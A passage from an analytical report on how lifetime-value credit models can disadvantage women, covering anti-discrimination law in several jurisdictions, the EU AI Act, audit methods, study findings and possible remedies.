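States have applied these laws to lending models. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that included its failure to test its underwriting models for disparate impact. The settlement concerned race and immigration status, not sex or profit.

The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions that federal law prohibits (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A similar argument could arise about sex if a lender changed its model specifically to approve more women.

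### The European Union

Directive 2004/113/EC requires EU countries to prohibit sex discrimination in goods and services offered to the public, including loans. Direct discrimination means treating a woman less favourably because of her sex. Indirect discrimination arises when an apparently neutral practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and the means are "appropriate and necessary". Once a woman establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the lender must prove there was none.

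The EU's Court of Justice took a strict view of direct discrimination in *Test-Achats* (2011). An EU directive had allowed countries to let insurers charge women and men different premiums if accurate statistics supported the difference. The Court struck out this exception with effect from 21 December 2012. As in *Manhart*, accurate statistics were not enough to justify the practice.

In 2018, a Finnish tribunal ruled on a case of direct discrimination in credit scoring. The lender Svea Ekonomi had refused a man online credit using a score based on his sex, first language, age and place of residence, without looking at his own income or payment history. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman. The tribunal prohibited the practice and threatened the company with a fine of €100,000.

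Neutral inputs are harder to judge. After *Test-Achats*, the European Commission issued guidelines that still let insurers use factors correlated with sex if they were true risk factors in their own right. For example, a car insurer could charge more for a powerful engine, even though more men drive such cars. A lender could make the same argument about loan size, but expected revenue is not a risk factor, so the argument is stronger for models that predict default than for models that predict lifetime value.

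Most cases on justification concern employment. In *Bilka* (1986), a German department store had excluded many part-time workers, most of them women, from its pension scheme. The Court of Justice ruled that the store could justify this only if the exclusion met a real business need and was appropriate and necessary for that purpose. In *Hill and Stapleton* (1998), the Court added that an employer cannot justify discrimination solely because avoiding it would cost more.

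If courts apply the same reasoning to credit, a lender will probably need a better argument than higher profit. It could argue that it must cover the fixed costs of small loans, and support this with its accounts. It would then have to explain why a higher minimum fee or a longer payback window would not be enough. However, lending is a commercial service, so a court might give a lender more freedom in choosing customers than an employer has in paying staff.

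The Consumer Credit Directive, 2023/2225, which EU countries now have to apply, adds a separate ban on discrimination in the conditions for getting credit. The ban covers all the grounds in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including sex, but allows different conditions if they are duly justified by objective criteria. The directive does not specify whether expected profit qualifies.

Passing the directive's creditworthiness assessment does not entitle anyone to a loan, so a woman can pass it and still fall below a lender's cutoff for lifetime value. If the assessment involves automated processing of personal data, she can ask for an explanation and a human review. A lender might argue that this right does not cover a separate profit forecast.

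### Does the EU's AI Act cover value models?

The AI Act classifies systems as high-risk if they are intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except when they detect fraud. Developers must check their data for bias, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight. Many lenders that use these systems must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. These duties do not prohibit a lender from pursuing profit, but they could reveal a gender gap.

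The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind.

The EU's AI Act does not mention lifetime value. On a narrow reading, creditworthiness means the prospect that a borrower will meet her obligations, which is how the EU's mortgage directive defines it for lenders' assessments. A model that predicts only revenue would then fall outside the Act's high-risk category. The Act's preamble supports a wider reading. It explains that credit scoring is high-risk because it determines people's access to money and essential services, and a cutoff based on lifetime value also determines that access.

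The use of the model matters too:

- **Approval.** A lifetime-value model that includes default probability and decides who gets a loan probably falls within the category, because evaluating creditworthiness is part of what it does. A lender could try to keep the default model and the revenue model separate and register only the first as high-risk. A court that looked at the whole decision might not accept this.
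- **Limits.** The Consumer Credit Directive requires a new creditworthiness assessment before any significant increase in the amount of credit. A model that makes that assessment is probably covered. One that only chooses the most profitable limit below a ceiling set by another model is a harder case.
- **Marketing.** A model that chooses who sees an advertisement is probably outside the category, since it does not decide whether anyone gets credit. That is less certain if it selects people for pre-approved offers.

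### The United Kingdom and South Africa

Britain's Equality Act 2010 has a test much like the EU's. A lender whose practice puts women at a particular disadvantage must show that the practice is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court ruled that claimants need not explain why a practice disadvantages their group. This would help a woman who can show that a model refuses women more often than men but cannot see how the model works.

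In the British case *Heskett v Secretary of State for Justice* (2020), the Court of Appeal confirmed that an employer cannot rely on cost alone, but accepted that the need to balance its budget could be a legitimate aim. A lender that would lose money on small loans could use this argument more easily than one that simply prefers larger loans.

The FCA's affordability rules do not oblige a lender to make every affordable loan, so they do not settle whether profit can justify a gender gap. Its Consumer Duty, in force since 2023 for products on sale, requires firms to offer fair value. This could matter to women who pay more because they are less price sensitive.

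South Africa's National Credit Act of 2005 deals with commercial reasons more directly. A lender may refuse an applicant on "reasonable commercial grounds" consistent with its usual risk management and underwriting. But it may not unfairly discriminate, directly or indirectly, in refusals, terms or costs on grounds that include sex and gender. The Act also lets lenders design their own scoring models, provided the models do not sort people by a prohibited ground. A gender-blind value model seems to meet this condition, but its effect on women could still amount to indirect discrimination.

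### Refusals, limits, prices and marketing compared

Legal protection is generally weakest in marketing. In the United States, Regulation B mostly protects people who have applied for credit. For those who have not, it prohibits statements that would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of her sex. Under the 2026 commentary, encouraging one group to apply cannot count as discouraging people who were not meant to see the message. A lender that advertises mainly to men because its model assigns them higher lifetime value therefore does not break this rule. Before this change, Skanderson and Ritter (2014) treated choosing who receives card offers as a fair-lending risk that banks should test for disparate impact.

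The EU's 2004 directive does not apply to the content of advertising, but it is less clear whether it covers the use of an algorithm to select who sees a loan advertisement.

The table applies each set of rules to a gender-blind value model that disadvantages women.

| Rules | Refusal | Limit | Price | Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | Allowed, unless the lender uses intentional proxies for sex | Same, including on existing accounts | Same | Bars only discouraging statements |
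| US states with disparate impact laws | Lender must justify the gap | Same | Same | Varies |
| European Union | Lender must show appropriate and necessary means | Same | Same; must disclose automated personalised offers | Advertising content exempt; targeting unclear |
| United Kingdom | Lender must show proportionate means | Same | Same, plus fair value | Unclear before a person seeks credit |
| South Africa | Commercial grounds allowed, but no unfair discrimination | Same ban on discrimination | Same ban on discrimination | Unclear before a person seeks credit |

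## How to detect and reduce the effect

A lender that wants to close a gender gap, or has to justify one, must first find out where the gap comes from. Checking the default model is not enough, because the model can be right about everyone's risk while the lender turns women away for another reason. An audit that can tell these causes apart has four steps:

1. Record each applicant's gender, or estimate it.
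2. Group applicants by predicted default, and compare the predictions with actual defaults, separately for women and men.
3. Compare approvals, limits, prices and marketing reach for women and men with the same default risk.
4. If women do worse at the same risk, work out how much of the difference in value comes from loan size, fees, defaults, retention and acquisition cost.

### Finding out applicants' gender

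Where the law permits, a lender can ask applicants their gender and keep the answers out of its models. According to *AI Bias*, an article from the Smith School of Business at Queen's University in Canada, the United States bars lenders from collecting or using gender data for non-mortgage credit models. The EU lets lenders collect the data but not train models on individuals' gender, and Singapore allows both.

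A lender without such data can estimate gender from first names, as Coots and colleagues did, though mistakes make a real gap look smaller. If there are equal numbers of women and men, and the method gets a share e of each group wrong, then

measured gap = true gap × (1 − 2e)

Suppose a lender approves 60 per cent of women and 70 per cent of men. If the method records the wrong gender for 10 per cent of each group, the auditor will see approval rates of 61 and 69 per cent. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) cites research in which the choice of method substantially changed estimates of racial gaps in mortgage prices. An auditor can guard against this by using two methods and reporting both results.

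### Comparing women and men at equal risk

*Gender-Intentional Credit Scoring* (Caire and Fernandez Vidal, 2024), a guide from CGAP, a financial inclusion group based at the World Bank, shows how to do the second step. Caire and Fernandez Vidal sorted 15,138 buy-now-pay-later loans from TymeBank, a South African digital bank, into five bands by the bank's gender-blind score. They then counted the "bad" loans, those repaid too late or too incompletely to be profitable.

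| Risk band | Bad loans, women | Bad loans, men |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (safest) | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 8.5% |
| 4 | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| 5 (riskiest) | 11.9% | 13.0% |

In four of the five score bands, women repaid better than men. An auditor should therefore use actual default rates, not raw scores, to decide which women and men carry equal risk. The auditor should also compare people with similar incomes and debts, since a lender may have to refuse a loan that an applicant cannot afford.

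Records of past loans leave out everyone the lender refused. Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2024), in *Equitable AI Challenge*, point out that a lender can fill this gap either by lending to all applicants for a while or by estimating how the refused applicants would have repaid. Approving a small random sample of applicants below the cutoff costs less than approving everyone and gives better evidence than an estimate.

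To check marketing, the auditor needs a list of everyone the lender could have contacted, with their credit scores, and can then see which of them received offers.

| Pattern | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Women default less than the model predicts, and men do not | The model overstates women's risk |
| Predictions are right, but the lender approves fewer women at the same risk | A value cutoff, or another rule unrelated to default |
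| The approval gap disappears among people who ask for the same amount | Refusals of small loans |
| Women get lower limits and often use them in full | Limits that hold down women's recorded value |
| Women pay higher rates at the same risk | Pricing by price sensitivity |
| Approvals are equal, but few women received offers | Selection before anyone applies |

Several causes can operate at once, so the order of the steps matters. An overestimate of women's default risk also lowers their estimated value, so the auditor has to correct it before measuring the remaining effect. A lender with its own models can then run a more direct test by ranking past applicants by default risk alone, approving the same number as before, and counting how many more women would be approved.

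### Why borrowers' default rates prove little

A value cutoff can disadvantage women and still produce equal default rates among female and male borrowers, which many lenders would take as a sign of equal treatment. Suppose every applicant has a 5 per cent chance of defaulting, and the lender refuses 40 per cent of the women because they want small loans. The women and men it accepts will both default at a rate of 5 per cent.

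Unequal default rates are also hard to interpret. Women can default less than men under a single cutoff, as explained earlier, so a lower default rate among female borrowers does not show that women were held to a stricter standard, contrary to what Caire and Fernandez Vidal argue. The useful comparison is between the women and men closest to the cutoff.

### Breaking down a gap in value

In the loan app example, the man was worth $18.20 to the lender and the woman $9.70. To explain the gap, an auditor can start with the woman's figures and replace them with the man's one at a time. Raising her loans from $60 to $100 adds $28.40 to her value. Using his rate of late payment then adds $7.70, and using his default probability subtracts $27.60, which brings her value to $18.20.

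The amount attributed to each factor depends on the order in which the factors are changed. If loan size is changed last, it accounts for only $20.50. Averaging over all possible orders, which gives the Shapley value, attributes $24.50 to loan size, $6.10 to late fees and minus $22.10 to defaults. Retention and acquisition cost contribute nothing here because they are the same for both borrowers.

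The next check depends on which component of lifetime value explains the gap. If loan size explains it, the auditor should find out whether women chose small loans or had low limits. If retention explains it, the lender may be forecasting women's behaviour from men's histories. If acquisition cost explains it, the lender may be counting advertising it has already paid for.

Another measure is how much factors such as a refused applicant's income and debt would have to change for the applicant to be approved. Fang and colleagues calculated this for mortgage applicants and found that refused women needed larger changes than refused men, even when the model passed standard fairness tests.

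Their model predicted repayment, so the changes an applicant needed to make to qualify would make them a better risk. But an applicant can meet a cutoff based on lifetime value without becoming a better risk. With a cutoff of $15, the woman in the loan app example would qualify if she borrowed $67.50 each time instead of $60, or if she kept borrowing $60 but paid late on 22 per cent of her loans instead of 8 per cent.

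### Using gender to predict default better

If the audit shows that a lender overestimates women's risk, the most direct remedy is to let the default model use gender. TymeBank does not do this, because of South African regulation, so Caire and Fernandez Vidal built their own models to simulate what a lender elsewhere could do. Each approach in the table approves as many of the bank's past borrowers as it can while keeping bad loans to about 5 per cent, compared with the actual figure of 7 per cent.

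| Approach | Women approved | Men approved | Bad loans, women | Bad loans, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-blind model, one cutoff | 78.6% | 78.9% | 4.3% | 6.4% |
| Gender as an input, one cutoff | 84.6% | 75.4% | 4.7% | 5.6% |
| Gender-blind model, separate cutoffs | 88.5% | 68.7% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Separate models for women and men | 89.6% | 69.7% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Adding gender to the model raised women's approvals by 6 percentage points. Separate models raised them by 9 points according to the guide's text and 11 according to its tables. Men's approvals fell in every case, but total lending rose by roughly 30 to 50 loans per 1,000 past borrowers. Most of the gain for women came from separate cutoffs, which need no new model.

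Moving from one cutoff to two accepts about ten more of every hundred women and about ten fewer of every hundred men. The bad rates imply that about 11 per cent of the added women had bad loans, compared with about 16 per cent of the removed men. The single cutoff had therefore excluded women who were safer than some of the men it accepted.

All of these people had already received loans from TymeBank, so the simulation does not show what would happen if the bank accepted women it had refused. Evidence from real lending comes from AB Bank Zambia, which in 2019 gave women extra points in a 14-item scorecard for very small business loans. Women's share of loans rose from 57 per cent to 60 per cent, and bad loans fell to 3.5 per cent for both women and men. However, the bank introduced the whole scorecard at the same time, so the points for gender may not explain all of the change.

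In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (2022), Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a larger simulation, using public data on more than 300,000 borrowers from an international online lender. They trained models under different legal rules and found that banning the use of gender substantially increased discrimination against women and slightly reduced profit. According to the university's article, letting the models use gender would have cut women's rejection rates by 30 to 50 per cent and left men's unchanged.

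Kelley and colleagues traced the problem to how developers build models. Most of the borrowers were men, so a model that minimises total error fits men best. When gender is missing, the training process also drops other inputs that are useful only in combination with it. The researchers found remedies for lenders that cannot use gender in decisions, such as rebalancing the training data to contain equal numbers of women and men. Estimating each applicant's gender reduced discrimination further and slightly increased profit, though some laws would treat an estimate the same as gender itself.

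By contrast, *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (Bansal, 2025) reports that removing protected characteristics did better on both fairness and profit than explicit corrections. The data was artificial, so this result deserves less weight than results from real borrowers.

The third study, *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History* (Chioda and colleagues, 2024), analysed about 123,000 RappiCard Mexico card holders who had no credit score when they applied. RappiCard Mexico is a credit card company part-owned by the delivery app Rappi. The study compared a single model for everyone, which included gender as an input, with separate models for women and men. Both approaches approved anyone whose predicted probability of default was 20 per cent or less.

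The separate models approved 12.3 per cent of the women whom the single model rejected, and rejected 4.0 per cent of the women it approved. Women's approval rate rose from about 54 to 58 per cent, while men's hardly changed. The default rate among approved borrowers rose slightly, from 9.8 to 10.2 per cent.

Chioda and colleagues attribute the gain to patterns in women's behaviour that a single model misses, but their accuracy figures give little support for this. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repays. Among women, the AUC was 0.744 for the single model and 0.740 for the separate one, so the separate model was no better at distinguishing women who would repay from those who would default. It may have approved more women simply because it gave them lower default probabilities on average.

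None of these methods changes how much a lender expects to earn from a borrower who repays. In the loan app example, the woman stayed below the cutoff even after the lender corrected its estimate of her risk. Caire and Fernandez Vidal counted loans without considering their size, so a lender that follows their advice could replace men who borrow a lot with women who borrow less.

The same problem arises when lenders set interest rates. Caire and Fernandez Vidal suggest setting each rate at the expected share of bad loans plus a fixed margin. In their invented example, this makes loans cheaper for most women, by up to 2 percentage points. A lender that sets rates by how sensitive borrowers are to price would pass on only part of that saving, as in the earlier pricing example.

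### Changing what the lender maximises

To close a gap in value, a lender has to change its objective. The simplest change is to stop using expected income in the decision and approve everyone who is a good enough risk and can afford the loan. Some of the best evidence on what this would cost also comes from RappiCard.

In slides on a later version of the study, Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2025) compare two models they trained, one to predict default and the other to predict whether a card would make a profit over 12 months. Choosing customers with the default model earned more, and its AUC was 0.796, compared with 0.598 for the profit model. In the version due to appear in the Journal of Financial Economics, however, Blumenstock, Chioda and colleagues (2026) report similar profits from the two models.

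The card's finances help explain why. The average card earned 63 pesos a month in interest but lost 53 to unpaid debts, and rewards used up nearly all of the 37 pesos from interchange fees. Most unprofitable customers had defaulted. The model could not reliably predict who would carry large debts and still repay.

A lender like RappiCard gives up little or nothing by ignoring expected income, but other lenders might lose more. RappiCard gave most of these customers similar limits, so a profit model had little variation in loan size to use, and 12 months is too short to measure loyalty. The profit model also predicted only whether a card made money, not how much.

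A lender could instead keep a value model but leave out late fees. This would rank the woman in the loan app example above the man, though neither would reach the $15 cutoff. The lender could still charge late fees. RappiCard earned 12 pesos a month per card from them, more than it earned from interest after subtracting unpaid debts, and its cards still lost about 14 pesos a month on average.

Ranking people by return per dollar lent also helps borrowers who want small loans, and it can suit a lender that is short of funds. Suppose the app has $6,000 to lend at a time, enough for 60 typical men or 100 typical women. Over eight loans each, the women would bring in about $3,470 and the men $2,590. Subtracting acquisition costs of $25 a person leaves $970 from the women and $1,090 from the men. But if these people have already applied, the lender has already spent most of the acquisition cost,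 so it would earn more by lending to the women.

A longer horizon can also bring the woman in the example over the cutoff, but the lender then relies on forecasts it cannot check for years.

Testing larger first loans is the best remedy where low limits have kept women's recorded value down. The lender would randomly offer some women $100 instead of $60 and follow both groups. In the example, the default probability could rise from 5 to about 8 per cent before the larger loans became less profitable than the smaller ones. Such a test seems worth running because women in the Peruvian pilot got larger loans without a detectable rise in defaults, though it will not help women who want only $60.

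### Adding a fairness constraint

A lender can also keep profit as its objective but limit the gap it will accept. It chooses whom to approve so as to maximise

Σ aᵢ × Vᵢ, subject to |approval rate of men − approval rate of women| ≤ ε

where aᵢ is 1 if the lender approves applicant i and 0 if it does not, Vᵢ is her lifetime value, and ε is the largest gap allowed. If the lender may use gender, the solution is to lower the value cutoff for women and raise it for men until the gap shrinks to ε.

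The effect depends on which rates the constraint compares. *Independence* requires equal approval rates for all women and all men. *Separation* requires equal approval rates for women and men who would repay, and equal approval rates for women and men who would default. *Sufficiency* requires that approved women and approved men repay at the same rate. A value cutoff can satisfy sufficiency while refusing many people who would repay, as the example of equal default rates showed.

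Testing for separation would detect such a cutoff if the outcome is repayment. In the legal example, the value cutoff let through 60 per cent of the women who had passed the default test and 87.5 per cent of the men. But if the lender defined a good customer as a profitable one, it could report that it had treated good customers equally.

Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, tested eight methods of correcting unfairness on seven sets of real credit data. They measured unfairness by the difference in error rates between two groups. Reducing the difference to below 0.2 cost an average of 4.9 per cent of profit, and removing it altogether cost more than 35 per cent.

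These figures are only a rough guide to the cost of closing a gender gap in value. The groups were borrowers under and over 25, not women and men. The researchers also assumed that every repaid loan earns the same return, 26.64 per cent, so no good payer was worth more than another. In the loan app example, replacing the man with the woman would cost the lender $8.50, almost half of his value to the lender. Accepting her as well as him would earn it $9.70. The cost of a constraint therefore depends heavily on whether the lender has the money to approve both applicants.

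*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) finds that the first improvements in fairness reduce predictive accuracy only slightly, but very strict fairness standards reduce it a lot. Fang and colleagues penalised their model when women who were refused credit had a harder path to approval than refused men. The penalty cut this difference by more than half, with a modest effect on accuracy and broadly stable credit losses. A version that accounted for one change causing others, such as higher income reducing a debt ratio, cut the difference by more than 90 per cent but increased credit losses. The lender's return on capital fell in both cases but stayed positive.

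*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) also works out the best possible trade-off between a decision maker's interests and many definitions of fairness, using bank loans as an example. It assumes that a bank would lend to everyone it knew would repay. A lender that ranks applicants by lifetime value would not, so applying the method here requires a different description of the lender's interests.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

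Many models can predict an outcome about equally well, and some will refuse fewer women than others. A lender can train many versions and choose the fairest of those that predict well enough.

*Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three working standards for whether a new model performs "well enough". It may be within one or two percentage points of the current model on the lender's chosen performance measure, or within the current model's margin of error. It may also be somewhat less accurate than the current model but better than an earlier one the lender used.

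The performance measure largely determines which models such a search can find. If models are judged on how accurately they predict default, one that ignores the lender's expected income can easily pass, because income from good payers does not affect that accuracy. If they are judged on total lifetime value, the same model may fail, and the search will cover only models that share the objective that caused the gap.

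### Including the borrower's welfare

Constraints on approval rates do not take into account what a loan does for the person who gets it. A lender or a public programme can include this directly, by ranking applicants on

(1 − α) × profit + α × welfare

where α is the weight given to the borrower's benefit. As an invented example, suppose that each loan she repays is worth $5 to the borrower and each default costs her $20. The expected benefit per loan is then $3.75 for the woman in the loan app example and $3.00 for the man. His loans earn the lender $5.40 each and hers $4.33, so she ranks first only if α is above about 0.59. Different guesses about the cost of a default would change that figure a great deal.

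*Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020) studies how to combine profit and welfare scores when both are uncertain. It also uses American credit scores to work out the welfare weights that fairness constraints imply. Only people within a limited range of the profit-maximising cutoff receive any weight, so a constraint on approval rates does nothing for a woman whose value is far below it, however much she would benefit from a loan.

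*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) recommends that a bank first define its own profit and then separately measure fairness from the applicants' point of view. Its lending example counts interest as profit and the whole loan as the cost of a default. The example assumes that reviewing an application costs nothing, which leaves out one of the main reasons lenders avoid small loans.

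### Lenders' objections

Smith also asked the people she interviewed how they define fairness. Most either did not consider it when building their models or thought that a model that did not use gender was fair by design. Others said their apps were fair because anyone with a smartphone could apply, or because they reached people whom banks ignored. Nobody defined fairness as giving women and men the same chance of a loan.

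Only one interviewee described a formal measure. Her company compares its revenue from each group with that group's risk, and adjusts interest rates if it earns too much from one group. Lenders call a common version of this an equal *loss ratio*, meaning that default losses divided by revenue are the same for each group. It protects women from paying too much for their risk, but Smith warns that a lender can equalise loss ratios and still refuse women more often.

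The loan app example shows how this could happen. The loss ratio is 52 per cent for the man and 34 per cent for the woman. To equalise the ratios without changing the man's fee, the lender would have to cut the woman's fee from 15 to about 9.5 per cent. Her value to the lender over eight loans would then be minus $15.60, and a lender that also used a value cutoff would refuse her.

Lenders' strongest objection is that some small loans lose money. In the example, a lender breaks even over eight loans to a woman who repays like the typical woman only if she borrows at least $46 each time. Several of Smith's interviewees stressed that their companies were start-ups under pressure from investors, and one thought most of the firms in her study were losing money. A lender in that position cannot take on many unprofitable customers. The typical woman in the example is profitable, though less so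 than the man, so the objection does not apply to her.

Someone has to pay for loans that do lose money. If the lender accepted one woman who borrows $40 for each typical man, it would lose about $4.60 on her, which it could recover by raising his fee from 15 to 15.6 per cent. Men could fairly object to paying for other people's loans, but charging everyone the same rate can already make safer borrowers pay for riskier ones. In Lithuania, this meant that women subsidised men. Lowering the fixed cost of a loan would avoid the conflict.

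In some countries, the law prevents lenders from using gender. This rules out separate cutoffs and models for women and men, and may make it hard to measure a gap between them. Lenders there can still drop late fees from their value models or lengthen the models' time horizon for everyone.

The broadest objection is about whether lenders should be responsible for correcting inequality. The chief executive of one lending company told Smith that women in his markets have less money than men on average, so a lower score for them can be accurate. He thought lending was a poor way to correct inequality, because a loan leaves people who cannot repay it worse off. This is a good argument against requiring equal approval rates regardless of risk, but a much weaker one against lending to a woman who can afford the loan and will probably repay it, even if she would earn the lender less than a man would.

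Smith accepts that fairness does not require identical results and that lenders must stay viable. She asks them to state which definition of fairness they use, publish how they test it, and check that pursuing profit does not disadvantage women. She also suggests letting borrowers help decide what counts as fair, though she acknowledges that they might prefer as many loans as possible, even if most went to men.

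### When more credit helps and when it harms

Getting a loan can improve a borrower's finances. Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael (2022) studied a large online lending platform that used more than traditional credit data. They identified "invisible primes", people with low credit scores and short credit histories who were unlikely to default. Loans to these people improved their later economic outcomes and earned the platform higher returns.

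Separate cutoffs can leave some borrowers worse off. In the TymeBank simulation, about one in nine of the additional women approved under separate cutoffs had a bad loan. The rest would gain access to credit, but those with bad loans could face debt collection and find it harder to borrow again. The lender can cover its losses with income from the other borrowers, but this doesn't help the women who default.

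Larger loans carry a similar risk. Agarwal and colleagues found that an extra $1,000 of card credit raised the chance of serious late payment among Americans with low credit scores. A lender that tests larger first loans should therefore check whether the women who get them fall behind on rent or borrow elsewhere to repay, which repayment records alone would not show. Smith raises the same concern about men, since a lender that ranks by expected revenue may offer them more than they can comfortably repay.

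The interest rate also matters. RappiCard's customers without a credit history paid between 55 and 87 per cent interest a year, depending on when they got the card. A woman who pays her bill in full each month avoids that interest and gains a credit history. A woman who would carry a balance for years could end up poorer with a higher limit, even though it could be worth a lot to the lender.
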